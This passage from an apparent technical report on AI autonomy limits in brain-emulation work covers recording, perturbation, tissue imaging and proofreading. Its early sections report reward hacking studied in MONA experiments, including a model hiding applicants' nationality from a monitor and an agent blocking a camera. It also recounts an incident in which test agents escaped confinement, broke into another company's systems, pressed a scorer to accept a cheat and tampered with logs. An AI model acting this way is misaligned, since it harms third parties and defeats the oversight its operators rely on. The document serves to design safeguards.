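One critic dismisses quantilizers as just a form of boxing. He calculates that a quantilizer does about as well as a perfect optimizer whose plans can be no longer than log₂(1/q) bits, or about 3.3 bits when q is 0.1. That may disappoint someone who hopes to make a superintelligence safe, but boxing can be enough for a lab that only wants its proofreading done. The main drawback is that a quantilizer never does anything the trusted source wouldn't. This hardly matters in proofreading, where people know what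 a good edit looks like, but it would make a quantilizer a poor way to look for new equations for a neuron.

### MONA: approval in place of later rewards

Quantilizers change how a system chooses among actions, while *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) changes what it learns from. The paper addresses reward hacking in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. Reward hacking occurs when the system earns a high reward in a way that its designers wouldn't want. The paper focuses on hacks that take several steps, because an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one.

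Suppose one program cleans up a brain recording and then fits a model to it. If training rewards the program for the final fit, it can learn to smooth away whatever is hard to fit, which earns an excellent score while each step looks reasonable.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with the rewards that come later. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The overseer must judge without seeing what the action led to. In the example, an expert would grade the cleaned recording without seeing the fit. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's judgement of the current step.

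They tried it in three settings, with the same rewards for both methods:

- **Writing tests, then code.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests covered whether they were correct but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. It got high rewards and wrote bad code. With MONA its rewards were lower, but its code did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.
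- **Loan decisions.** The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model did much worse, while the MONA model's results hardly moved.
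- **Blocking a camera.** In a simple grid world, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw the box go in. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it encouraged mentions of nationality, and the results barely changed. The monitor had little effect, so the difference between the two models came from how far ahead each was trained to optimize.

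Hacking returned when the overseer's approval depended on results. In another version of the loan task, the researchers scored each rewritten application by having a frozen copy of the model decide on it. The model soon learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the copy. An emulation team could easily make the same mistake by grading each cleaning step on how well a standard model fits the cleaned data.

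These experiments are small, and the researchers told the coding model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn. MONA doesn't stop single-step hacks, such as code that lists the expected answers. It also gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognize in advance, like AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought that current systems probably didn't need MONA and that developers should first watch more closely for reward hacking.

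### The Hugging Face incident

Eighteen months later, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models escaped, communicated through unauthorized channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

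The models had a narrow goal. According to OpenAI's earlier account, quoted in Fortune (2026), they acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sent two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) says that they spent six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt's summary of the report (2026) says that within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately shared a message board.

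The agents broke into another company's systems, which wasn't part of their task but was a way to pursue a higher score. Limiting their goal to passing one test didn't restrict what they did to reach it. An emulation team relies on the same kind of limit if it tells an agent only to raise a model's test score.

The comparison is limited because these models had reduced safeguards and hacking was their task, so the incident doesn't show how often an agent that fits brain models would do something similar. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI commissioned the outside review and restricted it to the events of 7–13 July. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the break-in, so the review didn't cover most of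 its history.

The incident isn't clear evidence in favor of capability control either, because OpenAI's confinement failed and the agents could do much more than it intended. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes plans to strengthen both kinds of control, by tightening network access and confinement and by changing how OpenAI trains its models. A lab can take an easier precaution before it starts an agent, by having somebody log in to the agent's account and try to reach the test data.

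### Choosing between the limits

A project lead can decide which limit to work on first by considering where the worst damage would be. If it would be outside the tool's output, as with a ruined tissue block, overwritten raw images or a leaked test set, the lead should first limit what the tool can do. People can test restrictions on its actions before the system runs, but they can't fully test what a trained system will try to do. If the worst damage would be a bad output that looks good, such as a tidy wiring map with invented branches, the lead should work on the objective, because a tool that can only write one file can still fill it with errors.

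A system that chooses its own steps needs limits first on what it can do and then on what it optimizes. This matters most for an agent that works across several stages, because its permissions from each stage add up.

Limiting what a tool can do doesn't stop people from accepting a convincing wrong answer and carrying it into the next stage. A tool with a narrow objective can still pursue it by means that nobody thought to forbid. For example, a team that gives its fitting program a fixed loss function (the error score the program must reduce) has defined what counts as a good fit, but must still keep the program away from the test recordings.

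## Recording brain activity

A tool that malfunctions during recording can injure or kill the animal. It can also produce a poor recording, which can't be redone once the brain has been cut up. Limiting what the AI can do is therefore the first priority at this stage.

AI can do three jobs at this stage: run the microscope or probe, turn the raw signal into activity traces for single neurons, and choose what to show or do to the animal next. A fixed tool (level 1) is enough for most of this work. The third job needs a bounded optimizer (level 2) and affects the animal most directly.

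### What current recordings capture

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. Most large recordings use calcium imaging, in which neurons are genetically modified to glow when calcium flows into them as they fire. The two-hour fish recording in the table comes from *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025), a public test of how well models predict a fish's brain activity. The smaller mouse recording comes from *Active learning of neural population dynamics using two-photon holographic optogenetics* (Wagenmaker, Mi and colleagues, 2024). The other rows are from Zanichelli and colleagues.

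| Animal and method | Neurons recorded | Measurements per second | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, calcium imaging | about 150 of 300 | 1.7 | 16 minutes per animal |
| Zebrafish larva, calcium imaging | 71,721 of roughly 100,000 | 1.1 | about 2 hours |
| Zebrafish larva, voltage imaging | 25,000 to 33,000 | over 200 | short, and from one fish |
| Mouse cortex, widest coverage | about 1 million of 70 million in the brain | typically 1 to 30 | minutes to hours |
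| Mouse motor cortex, one square millimetre | 500 to 700 | 20 | about 25 minutes |

Calcium imaging is slow compared with how fast neurons fire. Some motor neurons in fish embryos fire in bursts of 40 to 50 spikes a second, so a microscope that takes one measurement every 914 milliseconds can combine about 40 spikes into a single reading. Voltage imaging is fast enough to show individual spikes but is still in development. Electrodes time spikes to the millisecond, but they usually record from only a few hundred to a few thousand neurons.

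Recordings are also short. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that even the longest cover at most about 1% of the animal's life. Software that makes good use of recording time is more helpful when a lab has less time with an animal.

### Running the microscope

For *ZAPBench*, the fish lay with its head fixed and its tail free above a projected pattern. Software read electrical signals from the tail, estimated how hard the fish was trying to swim, and changed the speed of the pattern to match. The software made these changes too fast for a person to approve each one, but this was still level 1 autonomy, because people had written the rule that linked swimming to the pattern's speed and had chosen all nine sets of visual stimuli beforehand.

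Tracking a freely swimming larva is similar. The larva can move at 10 centimetres a second, so software has to keep moving the stage or a set of mirrors to hold its brain in view. Again, the software doesn't need to choose its own task. The tracking can still affect the result, because larvae swim less far, more slowly and less often when the chamber moves to follow them.

The light causes more serious problems. In ordinary light-sheet microscopy, the fish can see scattered laser light, which interferes with whatever the experimenters are showing it. Two-photon microscopes use infrared light, which the fish can't see, but its eyes absorb infrared and the exposure can be lethal. A program set to maximize image sharpness could easily learn to turn up the laser. A lab that uses software to tune its microscope should run the tuning on a test sample, then fix the laser power and block the beam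 from the eyes before putting the fish in.

### Extracting the signals

To get single-neuron traces from the raw fish video, Lueckmann and colleagues had to correct for the brain slowly changing shape during the session and then outline each cell. Existing programs weren't accurate enough, so people marked about 2,000 neurons by hand and used them to train a network that found the rest. As with slice alignment, the training was bounded optimization, and the trained network is a fixed tool.

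Electrode recordings need spike sorting because one electrode picks up spikes from several nearby neurons. Software groups the spikes by shape so that each group should come from one neuron. People then curate the groups by rejecting noise and joining groups that the software split by mistake. *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data* (Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues) describes a fixed pipeline for the computational part at the Allen Institute. Labs would most like to hand over the curation, because it can take an expert hours.

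*Spike sorting AI agent* (Lin, Marin-Llobet and colleagues, 2025) presents SpikeAgent, a language-model agent that plans the whole spike-sorting job, writes and runs its own code, and checks the resulting plots. For curation, several copies of a model that can read images each compare the plots for a group of spikes with examples of good and noisy groups, give reasons, and vote. In interactive mode, a researcher adjusts settings and approves steps, which makes SpikeAgent a supervised agent (level 3). Its automatic mode is closer to level 4, since it sets its own subtasks and runs code without approval.

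Lin and colleagues report that SpikeAgent's curation was at least as consistent as human experts' and took minutes instead of hours. But the experts are not a very firm standard. PaperStack, which publishes reviews of preprints, has one that appears to be about SpikeAgent but doesn't name it. The reviewer notes that the experts agreed with one another only 77.8–83.3% of the time, and that the tests used one minute of recording from one mouse and two minutes from another. It is also unclear whether the examples shown to the model came from the recordings it was tested on. A consistent agent can still make the same mistake every time, and comparing it with experts won't reveal any mistakes it shares with them.

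A less autonomous method does well on part of the job. *SLAy-ing oversplitting errors in high-density electrophysiology spike sorting* describes a fixed algorithm that joins wrongly split groups of spikes and agrees with human curators about 85% of the time across species, brain regions and probes. This result isn't directly comparable with SpikeAgent's, because SpikeAgent also has to reject noise.

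*SpikeLab*, another agent-based system for spike data, uses a language model but limits it to methods that experts have vetted and requires it to ask the user when a request is ambiguous. Its developers worry that language models otherwise make methodological errors without anyone noticing.

Sorting itself should therefore stay at level 1. An agent can serve as a second curator at level 3, while a person checks the groups on which the agent and the fixed tool disagree. If the raw recording is safe, a bad sort wastes only the time needed to redo it. But when the sorted spikes are used to choose what happens to the animal next, a sorting error leads to a stimulation that nobody can undo.

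### Why perturbations tell a modeller more

Suppose two neurons always fire together. One may be driving the other, or a third neuron may be driving both. A recording of the undisturbed brain can look the same in each case, and recording for longer won't help. This is one reason many different settings of a model can fit the same data. If an experimenter makes one neuron fire and the other stays silent, the first probably wasn't driving the second.

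A wiring map narrows down how a brain could work but doesn't show exactly how it does. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a project that switched on neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses.

There are far too many possible perturbations to try them all. Two-photon holographic optogenetics, the most precise method, uses neurons modified to fire when light hits them. A hologram splits a laser beam so that it hits several chosen cells at once, while a microscope records the other cells. With just 50 candidate cells, there are about 10^15 possible groups, and testing each group once would take about 27 million years at one trial every 0.75 seconds.

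### How software chooses the next perturbation

Closed-loop selection uses the results so far to decide what to try next. Morra, Fouke and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal photostimulation selection for iterative activity maps*, describe a fairly simple version for zebrafish, called OPhELIA. In its basic form it works like this:

1. For every pair of a stimulated target and another neuron, the software keeps an estimate p of the chance that the neuron responds. After S responses in T trials, p = (S + 1)/(T + 2). The software also keeps a variance, which shows how uncertain the estimate is.
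2. It gives each pair a score of (1 − 2|p − 0.5|) × variance. The score is high when p is near one half and the variance is large. Adding up a target's scores over all the other neurons gives a rough measure of how much the lab would learn by stimulating it.
3. The instrument stimulates the target with the highest total.
4. The software notes which neurons responded, updates its estimates and goes back to the scoring.

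A pair that the lab has never tested scores 0.083. The score falls to 0.019 if the neuron responded in five of ten trials, and to 0.001 if it responded in all ten. The software therefore soon stops testing reliable connections and moves on to uncertain ones.

The score can also lead the software to keep stimulating a neuron when there is little left to learn about p. A neuron that responds at random half the time still scores 0.0024 after 50 responses in 100 trials, more than the neuron that responded ten times out of ten, although the lab by then knows quite precisely that p is about one half. A limit on repeats would prevent this.

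Morra and colleagues also tested versions that use the fish's activity before any stimulation to help predict which targets will be informative. In each of three fish, they stimulated five candidate targets in 21 different groups, with 12 trials per group, and monitored 500 other neurons for responses. They treated the map from all 252 trials as the correct answer. With 5% of the trials, OPhELIA combined with compressed sensing, a technique that assumes most connections are absent, came closer to that map than the three other methods tested.

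Five per cent is about 13 trials, so at least eight of the 21 groups had no trial and the software had to infer their effects. "Closer" also means closer to the lab's own full map, which could be wrong. The method assumes that the laser activated its target each time, and a slightly inaccurate aim would cause errors in both the short map and the full one.

Wagenmaker and colleagues stimulated groups of 10 to 20 neurons in mouse motor cortex, in about 2,000 trials per session. Each trial had 150 milliseconds of light and 600 milliseconds to observe the response. They had noticed that hundreds of neurons tend to vary together in a few dozen patterns, so their algorithm aims half its trials at the patterns that seem to matter and spreads the other half evenly, in case its early estimates are wrong. They held out 20 of the 100 stimulation groups for testing. In many cases the algorithm needed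 about half as much data as random selection to predict responses equally well, and in the worst cases it did no better than random.

Both teams replayed trials they had already recorded and let the software choose which ones to look at next. This tests the software's choices fairly, but it can't show what happens when the software controls a laser pointed at a living brain.

Live selection requires level 2 autonomy. The mouse experiment took 25 minutes, but it would have taken over five and a half hours if a person had spent ten seconds approving each of its 2,000 trials. People can instead approve the full set of options in advance and let the optimizer choose among them. An agent that invented its own perturbations during the session would have more autonomy than the task requires, when mistakes are permanent.

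### Limits for the live experiment

A lab could hold the optimizer to level 2 with four rules. None of the studies above proposes them as a set.

The optimizer should choose only from a menu that people have approved. The menu should list the cells the optimizer may target, how many it may hit at once, how long a pulse may last, and how often it may repeat one. It should also cover visual stimuli, sounds and anything meant to frighten the animal.

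The instrument should enforce limits on light and session length through a controller that the optimizer can't reprogram, because the optimizer's score may leave out the harm that light does. OPhELIA's score counts neither heating nor light damage, although Morra and colleagues name both among the main constraints on these experiments. Limiting each pulse is not enough, because small doses add up. *Technical Development of Two-Photon Optogenetic Stimulation* (2025) describes a setup that used about 5 milliwatts per cell. At that power, a group of 20 cells would receive 100 milliwatts at once, and 2,000 pulses of 150 milliseconds would add up to five minutes of light. The controller should therefore cap the power per cell, the total power at any moment and the total energy over the session, and close the shutter when any cap is reached.

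No single dose is safe for every set-up, because heating depends on the laser, the depth and the tissue, so the lab has to find its own limits on other animals first. It should also set the session length on welfare grounds, because the preparation may not limit it. Zebrafish larvae breathe through their skin until about day 15 and can go without food for a long time, so a program could keep one under the microscope for many hours. Ethics committees usually have to approve experiments on fish and mice. European Union law covers vertebrates, including larvae that feed themselves, but not worms or flies, so for those animals the project's own cap may be the only one. Someone who can end the session if the animal looks unwell should be in the room.

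The instrument should save the raw data before any AI changes it. Closed-loop experiments need processed signals immediately, so the instrument has to write one copy to storage that the AI can't alter and send another to the software. The *ZAPBench* video has about 1.5 trillion voxels, or three terabytes at two bytes each, which is small enough to keep in full.

A named person should approve each new kind of perturbation. A longer pulse, a different brain region, or silencing cells instead of exciting them would need this approval, but a new group of cells within the approved limits would not. An agent may suggest new kinds of perturbation between sessions. The person who approves them should be responsible for the animals and not for the model's score.

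### What a fixed menu can miss

The most informative experiment may not be among the preset options. Wagenmaker and colleagues think their algorithm might have done better if it had not been limited to 100 preset groups. They also tested it in a computer simulation where it could design its own stimulation patterns, subject to a cap on total stimulation. In three of the four datasets, it needed between half and two-thirds as much data as simpler methods. That is no better than its best results with the preset groups, so the limit may have mattered less than they suspected, although the two tests measured different things.

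A larger loss could come from effects the menu's designers didn't anticipate. Some of the worm's signalling chemicals act over seconds to hours. If every menu entry is a 150-millisecond pulse followed by 600 milliseconds of observation, the lab will miss most of what these chemicals do. The optimizer won't detect the gap, because it estimates uncertainty only for quantities already in its model.

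The lab can reduce this drawback by writing the menu as ranges instead of a short list, so that the optimizer can form any group within the caps. It can also set aside some trials for perturbations that people choose because they expect the model to predict them wrongly, and hold others back for the final test. The lab should try stranger ideas, such as minutes of continuous stimulation, in other larvae first. Those larvae are easier to replace than the one whose brain a team will spend years tracing, which should receive only kinds of perturbation that have already left other larvae unharmed.

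## Preparing and imaging the tissue

After the recording ends, the lab kills the animal, then prepares and images its brain. Almost none of these steps can be undone. A fixed tool (level 1) can do nearly all of this work. A bounded optimizer (level 2) is useful beforehand, for improving the methods on brains the lab doesn't need to keep.

### What happens to the tissue

Technicians first fix the brain by flushing it, as the animal dies, with chemicals that hold its structure in place. Then they take the brain out. They get only one attempt per brain, and no later step can restore structure that poor fixation has destroyed.

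For electron microscopy, they then stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes stand out. For expansion microscopy, they embed slices 50 to 70 micrometres thick in a gel that swells in water. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a protocol that uses three gels in turn, takes four to five days and enlarges the tissue about 24 times. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres, but in tissue expanded this much it can show features originally about 15 nanometres across. A lab can't undo either treatment, so it has to choose one for each piece of tissue.

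Electron microscopy also needs much thinner layers, and not every method preserves them. Array tomography keeps its sections, 30 to 50 nanometres thick, on tape or a wafer, so the lab can stain or image them again. A serial block-face microscope images the surface of the block, shaves off 25 to 100 nanometres with a diamond knife and discards the shaving. A focused ion beam removes 5 to 20 nanometres at a time, which gives the finest depth resolution but destroys each layer.

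Losing even two consecutive 30-nanometre sections can remove one of the thinnest axons, which are about 50 nanometres wide, if it runs parallel to the cut. Axons that cross the gap reappear in slightly different places, and somebody has to work out which ends belong together. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images at 20-nanometre spacing. If tracing failed at one in 10,000 of those steps, the traced axon would break five times on average. Molecular barcodes may eventually help to reconnect the pieces.

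A lab that spoils a brain can start on another, but if it had already recorded the spoiled one, it has to repeat the recording and the perturbations on the new animal, whose wiring will be somewhat different.

### Improving a protocol and carrying it out

Software could search for the best fixative strength, staining time and gel recipe, scoring each combination by how clearly the membranes show up or how evenly the tissue swells. A bounded optimizer is suitable for this on practice tissue. For the recorded brain, people should choose every setting beforehand, and a technician or a fixed controller should follow that locked protocol.

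An agent that adjusted the recorded brain's chemistry as it went along would have little evidence to guide it, because the lab can't see how well fixation worked until the tissue is under the microscope. A locked protocol leaves no room to improvise, so the lab has to plan for problems such as a blocked tube or a chipped knife. Cutting can pause until a person steps in, but fixation can't, because the tissue soon starts to decay. The protocol should therefore specify in advance what to do if the flow drops.

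A lab needs many practice runs to show that a protocol is reliable. A protocol that fails 45% of the time would still succeed on five brains in a row about one time in twenty. To rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence, the lab needs 29 successes in a row. That is realistic for fish larvae but much harder for mice, and an ethics committee would have to weigh the extra deaths. At least some of the practice animals should go through the full recording first, in case hours under a laser change how the tissue absorbs the chemicals.

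### What automated laboratories have done

Language models have begun to run experiments of this kind, though neither of the two studies below involved brain tissue. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, to lower the cost of making a fluorescent protein outside living cells. GPT-5 designed plates of 78 recipes with four copies of each. Software checked the layout, controls and volumes. Robots then mixed the recipes and measured the yield, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round.

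Smith and colleagues report 29,527 recipes on 480 plates over six months, although their counts for the six rounds add up to 28,008. The best recipe made a gram of protein for $422. The best earlier method cost $698 per gram, a figure they calculated from that method's publication.

People still prepared the reagents and loaded and unloaded the machines. When copies of the same recipe gave very different yields in the first round, they reformulated several stock solutions. They also bought new reagents that GPT-5 had suggested. After the third round, they changed the DNA template and improved the cell extract, then gave GPT-5 internet access, more data and the paper describing the earlier record. Results improved sharply in the next round, but so much had changed at once that it's impossible to tell from the study how much of the improvement came from GPT-5.

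In OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), GPT-5, a general-purpose model, worked mostly as a bounded optimizer because people chose the score to optimize and the list of reagents. The paper describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science. A lab can iterate on practice tissue but gets only one attempt with a recorded brain.

The study also shows that a recipe may not work as well under different conditions. The cheapest recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre in two-millilitre tubes but only 0.29 in the small wells of a plate, probably in part because less oxygen reached the liquid. A staining recipe tuned on thin slices could similarly fail in a whole brain, where the chemicals must travel much further, so the last round of practice should use whole brains.

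Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, put tighter limits on their agent. It measured 28 samples from a dye-making reaction, covering six oxidants at four doses each, plus four controls. A researcher approved the goal, the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the samples the agent could use. Within those limits, the agent chose what to measure next and interpreted the results without further approval. At one point, it worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher. It got usable data from 26 samples and flagged the other two as possible failed transfers.

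Software refused 12 of the agent's requests in the first 52 minutes, including one made before the researcher had enabled the agent's access to the instrument. But the limits were less secure against people. About 20 minutes after approving the plan, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the cap from 20 injections to 30. The system had no way to amend an approved plan, so the change went into the record without a new approval. The agent used only 20 injections, the original cap. A lab with an irreplaceable brain should require the same signature to change a protocol as to approve it.

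Published scales of laboratory autonomy do not help much in deciding what to trust with such a brain. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) places A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, at the fourth of five levels, while *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) uses it as its example of the fifth. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), the A-Lab researchers published a correction in January 2026 that revised their claims about how new the materials were and how well the syntheses had worked. A system can rank high on autonomy and still get things wrong, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends reporting autonomy separately from reliability and risk.

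*Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* also calls full autonomy an unacceptable risk at large shared facilities, partly because failures there are expensive. The same reasoning applies to a recorded brain. One of the levels in *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) suits tissue work better, because it lets a system choose and run experiments only within a safe domain that people define in advance, which here would be practice tissue. Someone should still watch the cutting of the real brain because, as *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) points out, automated laboratories remain poor at recovering from faults.

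### How SmartEM decides where to look closely

A single-beam electron microscope builds up an image by resting its beam on one pixel after another, usually for about 1,000 nanoseconds each. Shorter stops make noisier images, which cause more split and merge errors. But Meirovitch, Chandok and colleagues (2025), in *SmartEM*, found that software could trace most areas of a mouse cortex sample accurately at 150 nanoseconds or less, while about a quarter needed longer. Their system spends the extra time only where it expects to need it:

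1. Before the main run, the microscope images sample areas at many speeds. Software segments every version and treats the result from the slowest scan as correct.
2. The team trains a network to predict, from a fast image, where its segmentation will differ from the slow one.
3. In the main run, the microscope scans every pixel quickly, for example at 75 nanoseconds.
4. The network marks the places where tracing is likely to fail and adds a margin around each.
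5. The microscope immediately rescans those places slowly, for example at 800 nanoseconds.
6. Software pastes the slow pixels into the fast image, and another network finds the cell borders in the mixture.

The average time per pixel is the quick scan's time plus the slow scan's time multiplied by the fraction of pixels rescanned. With a tenth of the pixels rescanned, the average is 75 + 0.1 × 800 = 155 nanoseconds. Meirovitch and colleagues also imaged a block with only 3% of pixels rescanned, at an average of 99 nanoseconds.

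They estimate that a trillion pixels of mouse cortex would take 42 hours with SmartEM and 212 hours with ordinary scanning of the same quality. For worm tissue, the estimates are 83 and 220 hours. These figures count only the time the beam is on. *Analysis of smart imaging runtime* (Athey, Sawmya and colleagues, 2025) adds the time for moving between tiles, focusing and running the networks. With its default values for a job of 720 tiles, and a tenth of each tile rescanned, its formulas give about 30 hours for ordinary imaging and 12.5 for SmartEM. SmartEM's time falls to 9.6 hours if the computer analyses one tile while the microscope scans the next. A fivefold saving in beam time therefore becomes a two- to threefold saving overall. If more than 70% of each tile needed a rescan, SmartEM without this overlap would be slower than ordinary imaging.

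That is still a large saving for a lab that can't afford a microscope with dozens of beams. The evidence comes mostly from SmartEM's developers. Thermo Fisher made both microscopes used in the main tests, and Harvard Gazette (2026) lists the company among the partners.

### What SmartEM could miss

The trained network is a fixed tool, but it determines which parts of the brain don't get a detailed scan. It selects only places where a slower scan would change the segmentation, which leaves three kinds of gaps.

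If the software makes the same mistake on the fast and slow images, the network has no basis for requesting a rescan, even though a better tracing program might later have traced the slow image correctly. The network also ignores details that don't affect tracing, such as the tiny sacs of neurotransmitter inside a synapse, which modellers may want for estimating the synapse's strength. A lab can train SmartEM to rescan synapses too, but the lab has to know in advance which details will matter. The network may also do badly on tissue unlike its training samples. Athey and colleagues assume that it works equally well everywhere and do not examine that assumption.

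The tests so far can't rule out these problems. Meirovitch and colleagues imaged two blocks, the larger of which was 118 by 102 by 3 micrometres. A mouse brain has about 14 million times that volume. On three dendrites, the software correctly traced 65% of the spines, the small outgrowths that carry synapses, compared with 67% in an earlier human dataset. The researchers checked for merge errors only by eye and found no catastrophic ones, but a block 3 micrometres deep is too thin to show whether long axons stay separate.

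SmartEM can also use a generative network to make the patchwork of fast and slow scans look like one uniform slow scan. The result is easier to look at, but it hides which areas were scanned only quickly. The lab should keep the original patchwork and let proofreaders see the map of rescanned areas.

If the sections are on tape, the lab can rescan a missed area later. Meirovitch and colleagues also suggest using SmartEM on block-face microscopes, where they expect it to save even more time. But those microscopes destroy each layer soon after imaging it, so the network's choices would be permanent. Until someone has tested SmartEM on much larger volumes, a lab should use it on a recorded brain only if it keeps the sections.

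### Compressing and deleting the images

Once the sections are gone, deleting the raw images is as irreversible as cutting the brain. The data volumes below are calculated from the brain sizes, resolution and compression ratio that Zanichelli and colleagues give, assuming two bytes per voxel. A petabyte is a thousand terabytes, an exabyte is a thousand petabytes and a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes.

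| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Voxels at 10-nanometre resolution | 500 quadrillion | 1.2 sextillion |
| Raw images | 1 exabyte | 2.4 zettabytes |
| After 128-fold compression | about 8 petabytes | about 19 exabytes |

Asimov Press puts the mouse brain at about 500 petabytes, which is consistent with storing one byte per voxel. Backups would double or triple these amounts. The raw human images alone would fill about 15% of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025.

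Zanichelli and colleagues take the 128-fold ratio from a 2024 paper on a tool called EM-compressor, and report that this much compression doesn't harm later reconstruction. This standard is similar to SmartEM's and has the same weakness, because an image can be good enough for tracing but have lost details that a modeller needs. They think early whole-brain projects will probably have to keep enough raw data to show structures inside cells, since nobody yet knows which details an emulation requires.

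Physicists at CERN already discard most of their data as it arrives. Their detectors can produce about a petabyte per second, which filters and compression reduce to about 50 terabytes. A one-year scan of a human brain would produce some 600 terabits per second and would probably need similar filtering and compression. But nobody can rescan a destroyed section, whereas a collider can produce more collisions of the same kind the next day.

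A cubic millimetre of tissue would take about two petabytes at the same resolution, and a fish larva's brain is smaller than that, so a fish project can keep everything. A mouse project may need to delete raw images, but it should wait until people have proofread the map and a named person has approved the deletion. That person should first see how compressed samples perform on tracing and on the structures inside synapses. The project could also permanently keep a random 1% of the raw images, which for a mouse would take about 10 petabytes, slightly more than the whole compressed dataset.

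### A limit for each step

The limits below are proposals for a brain that a lab has already recorded.

| Step | What AI may do beforehand | Limit on the recorded brain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation, staining or expansion | tune the settings on practice tissue | a locked protocol, with rehearsed responses to faults |
| Cutting | suggest knife speed and thickness from practice blocks | a fixed controller, with a person present who can stop it |
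| Imaging | train the rescan network and choose scan speeds on samples | fixed speeds, sections kept, and a minimum rescan share that the network can't lower |
| Compression and deletion | compare methods on copies | no permission to delete; a named person approves |

A lab using SmartEM can check the network's choices while it still has the sections. After each batch, software picks 300 tiles at random, including ones the network classified as easy, and the microscope scans each one slowly in full. A tile fails if the slow scan changes which pieces of neuron are grouped together. People also examine 50 of the tiles for details inside the synapses, which the automatic comparison would miss.

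At 800 nanoseconds per pixel, a tile of 2,048 by 1,768 pixels takes about three seconds to scan and perhaps four to reach and focus on, so the check of 300 tiles takes about 35 minutes. If the true failure rate were 1%, all 300 would pass only about one time in twenty. But a trillion pixels make about 276,000 such tiles, so even a failure rate just under 1% could leave more than 2,700 faulty ones. Testing for a rate of 0.1% takes 3,000 tiles and nearly six hours, still much less than the 170 hours of beam time that SmartEM saves. The lab should repeat the check for each major brain region, because the average failure rate can be low even if the network fails often in one region. If a region fails, the lab should scan all of it slowly before putting the sections into storage.

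## Tracing neurons and correcting the tracing

A lab can redo a bad tracing from the stored images, so it could give software more freedom here, but the task doesn't need much autonomy. Fixed tools (level 1) can already propose many corrections, and a supervised agent (level 3) is worth trying only on the unusual cases those tools leave unresolved. The main danger is a wrong correction that looks right, because the modellers will build on it.

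### How errors spread into circuits

Segmentation often works in two steps. A neural network estimates how likely neighbouring points in the image are to belong to the same cell. A second program groups the points into segments, stopping where the network has found a membrane. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) segmented part of a mouse brain this way in *Probe-EM*. The male fly project instead used a network that grows each segment outwards from a starting point. According to *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025), it produced about 90 million segments for an animal with fewer than 170,000 neurons, so most segments were fragments.

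Split and merge errors tend to start where a section is missing, damaged or unevenly stained, but they do different kinds of harm. If software merges two unrelated neurons that each receive signals from 100 cells and send signals to 100 others, the merged cell has 200 inputs and 200 outputs. That makes 40,000 two-step routes through the merged cell, but only 20,000 of them exist in the animal, 10,000 through each neuron. The merge also falsely links every circuit that includes one neuron to every circuit that includes the other.

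A split error removes routes but adds no false ones. If the software cuts off a branch with ten of a neuron's outputs, the map loses 1,000 routes, but the loose fragment remains as a sign that something is missing. Merge errors also usually take people longer to correct than splits. Developers therefore often tune segmentation to avoid merges, accepting more splits.

As a result, much of proofreading is joining pieces. Huang and colleagues at Janelia describe three kinds of work. In cleaving, people cut apart false merges. In focused proofreading, software shows them two segments that might belong together, and they accept or reject the join. In orphan linking, they start from a loose fragment and search around it for the neuron it came from, which takes longer because they have no suggested match to check.

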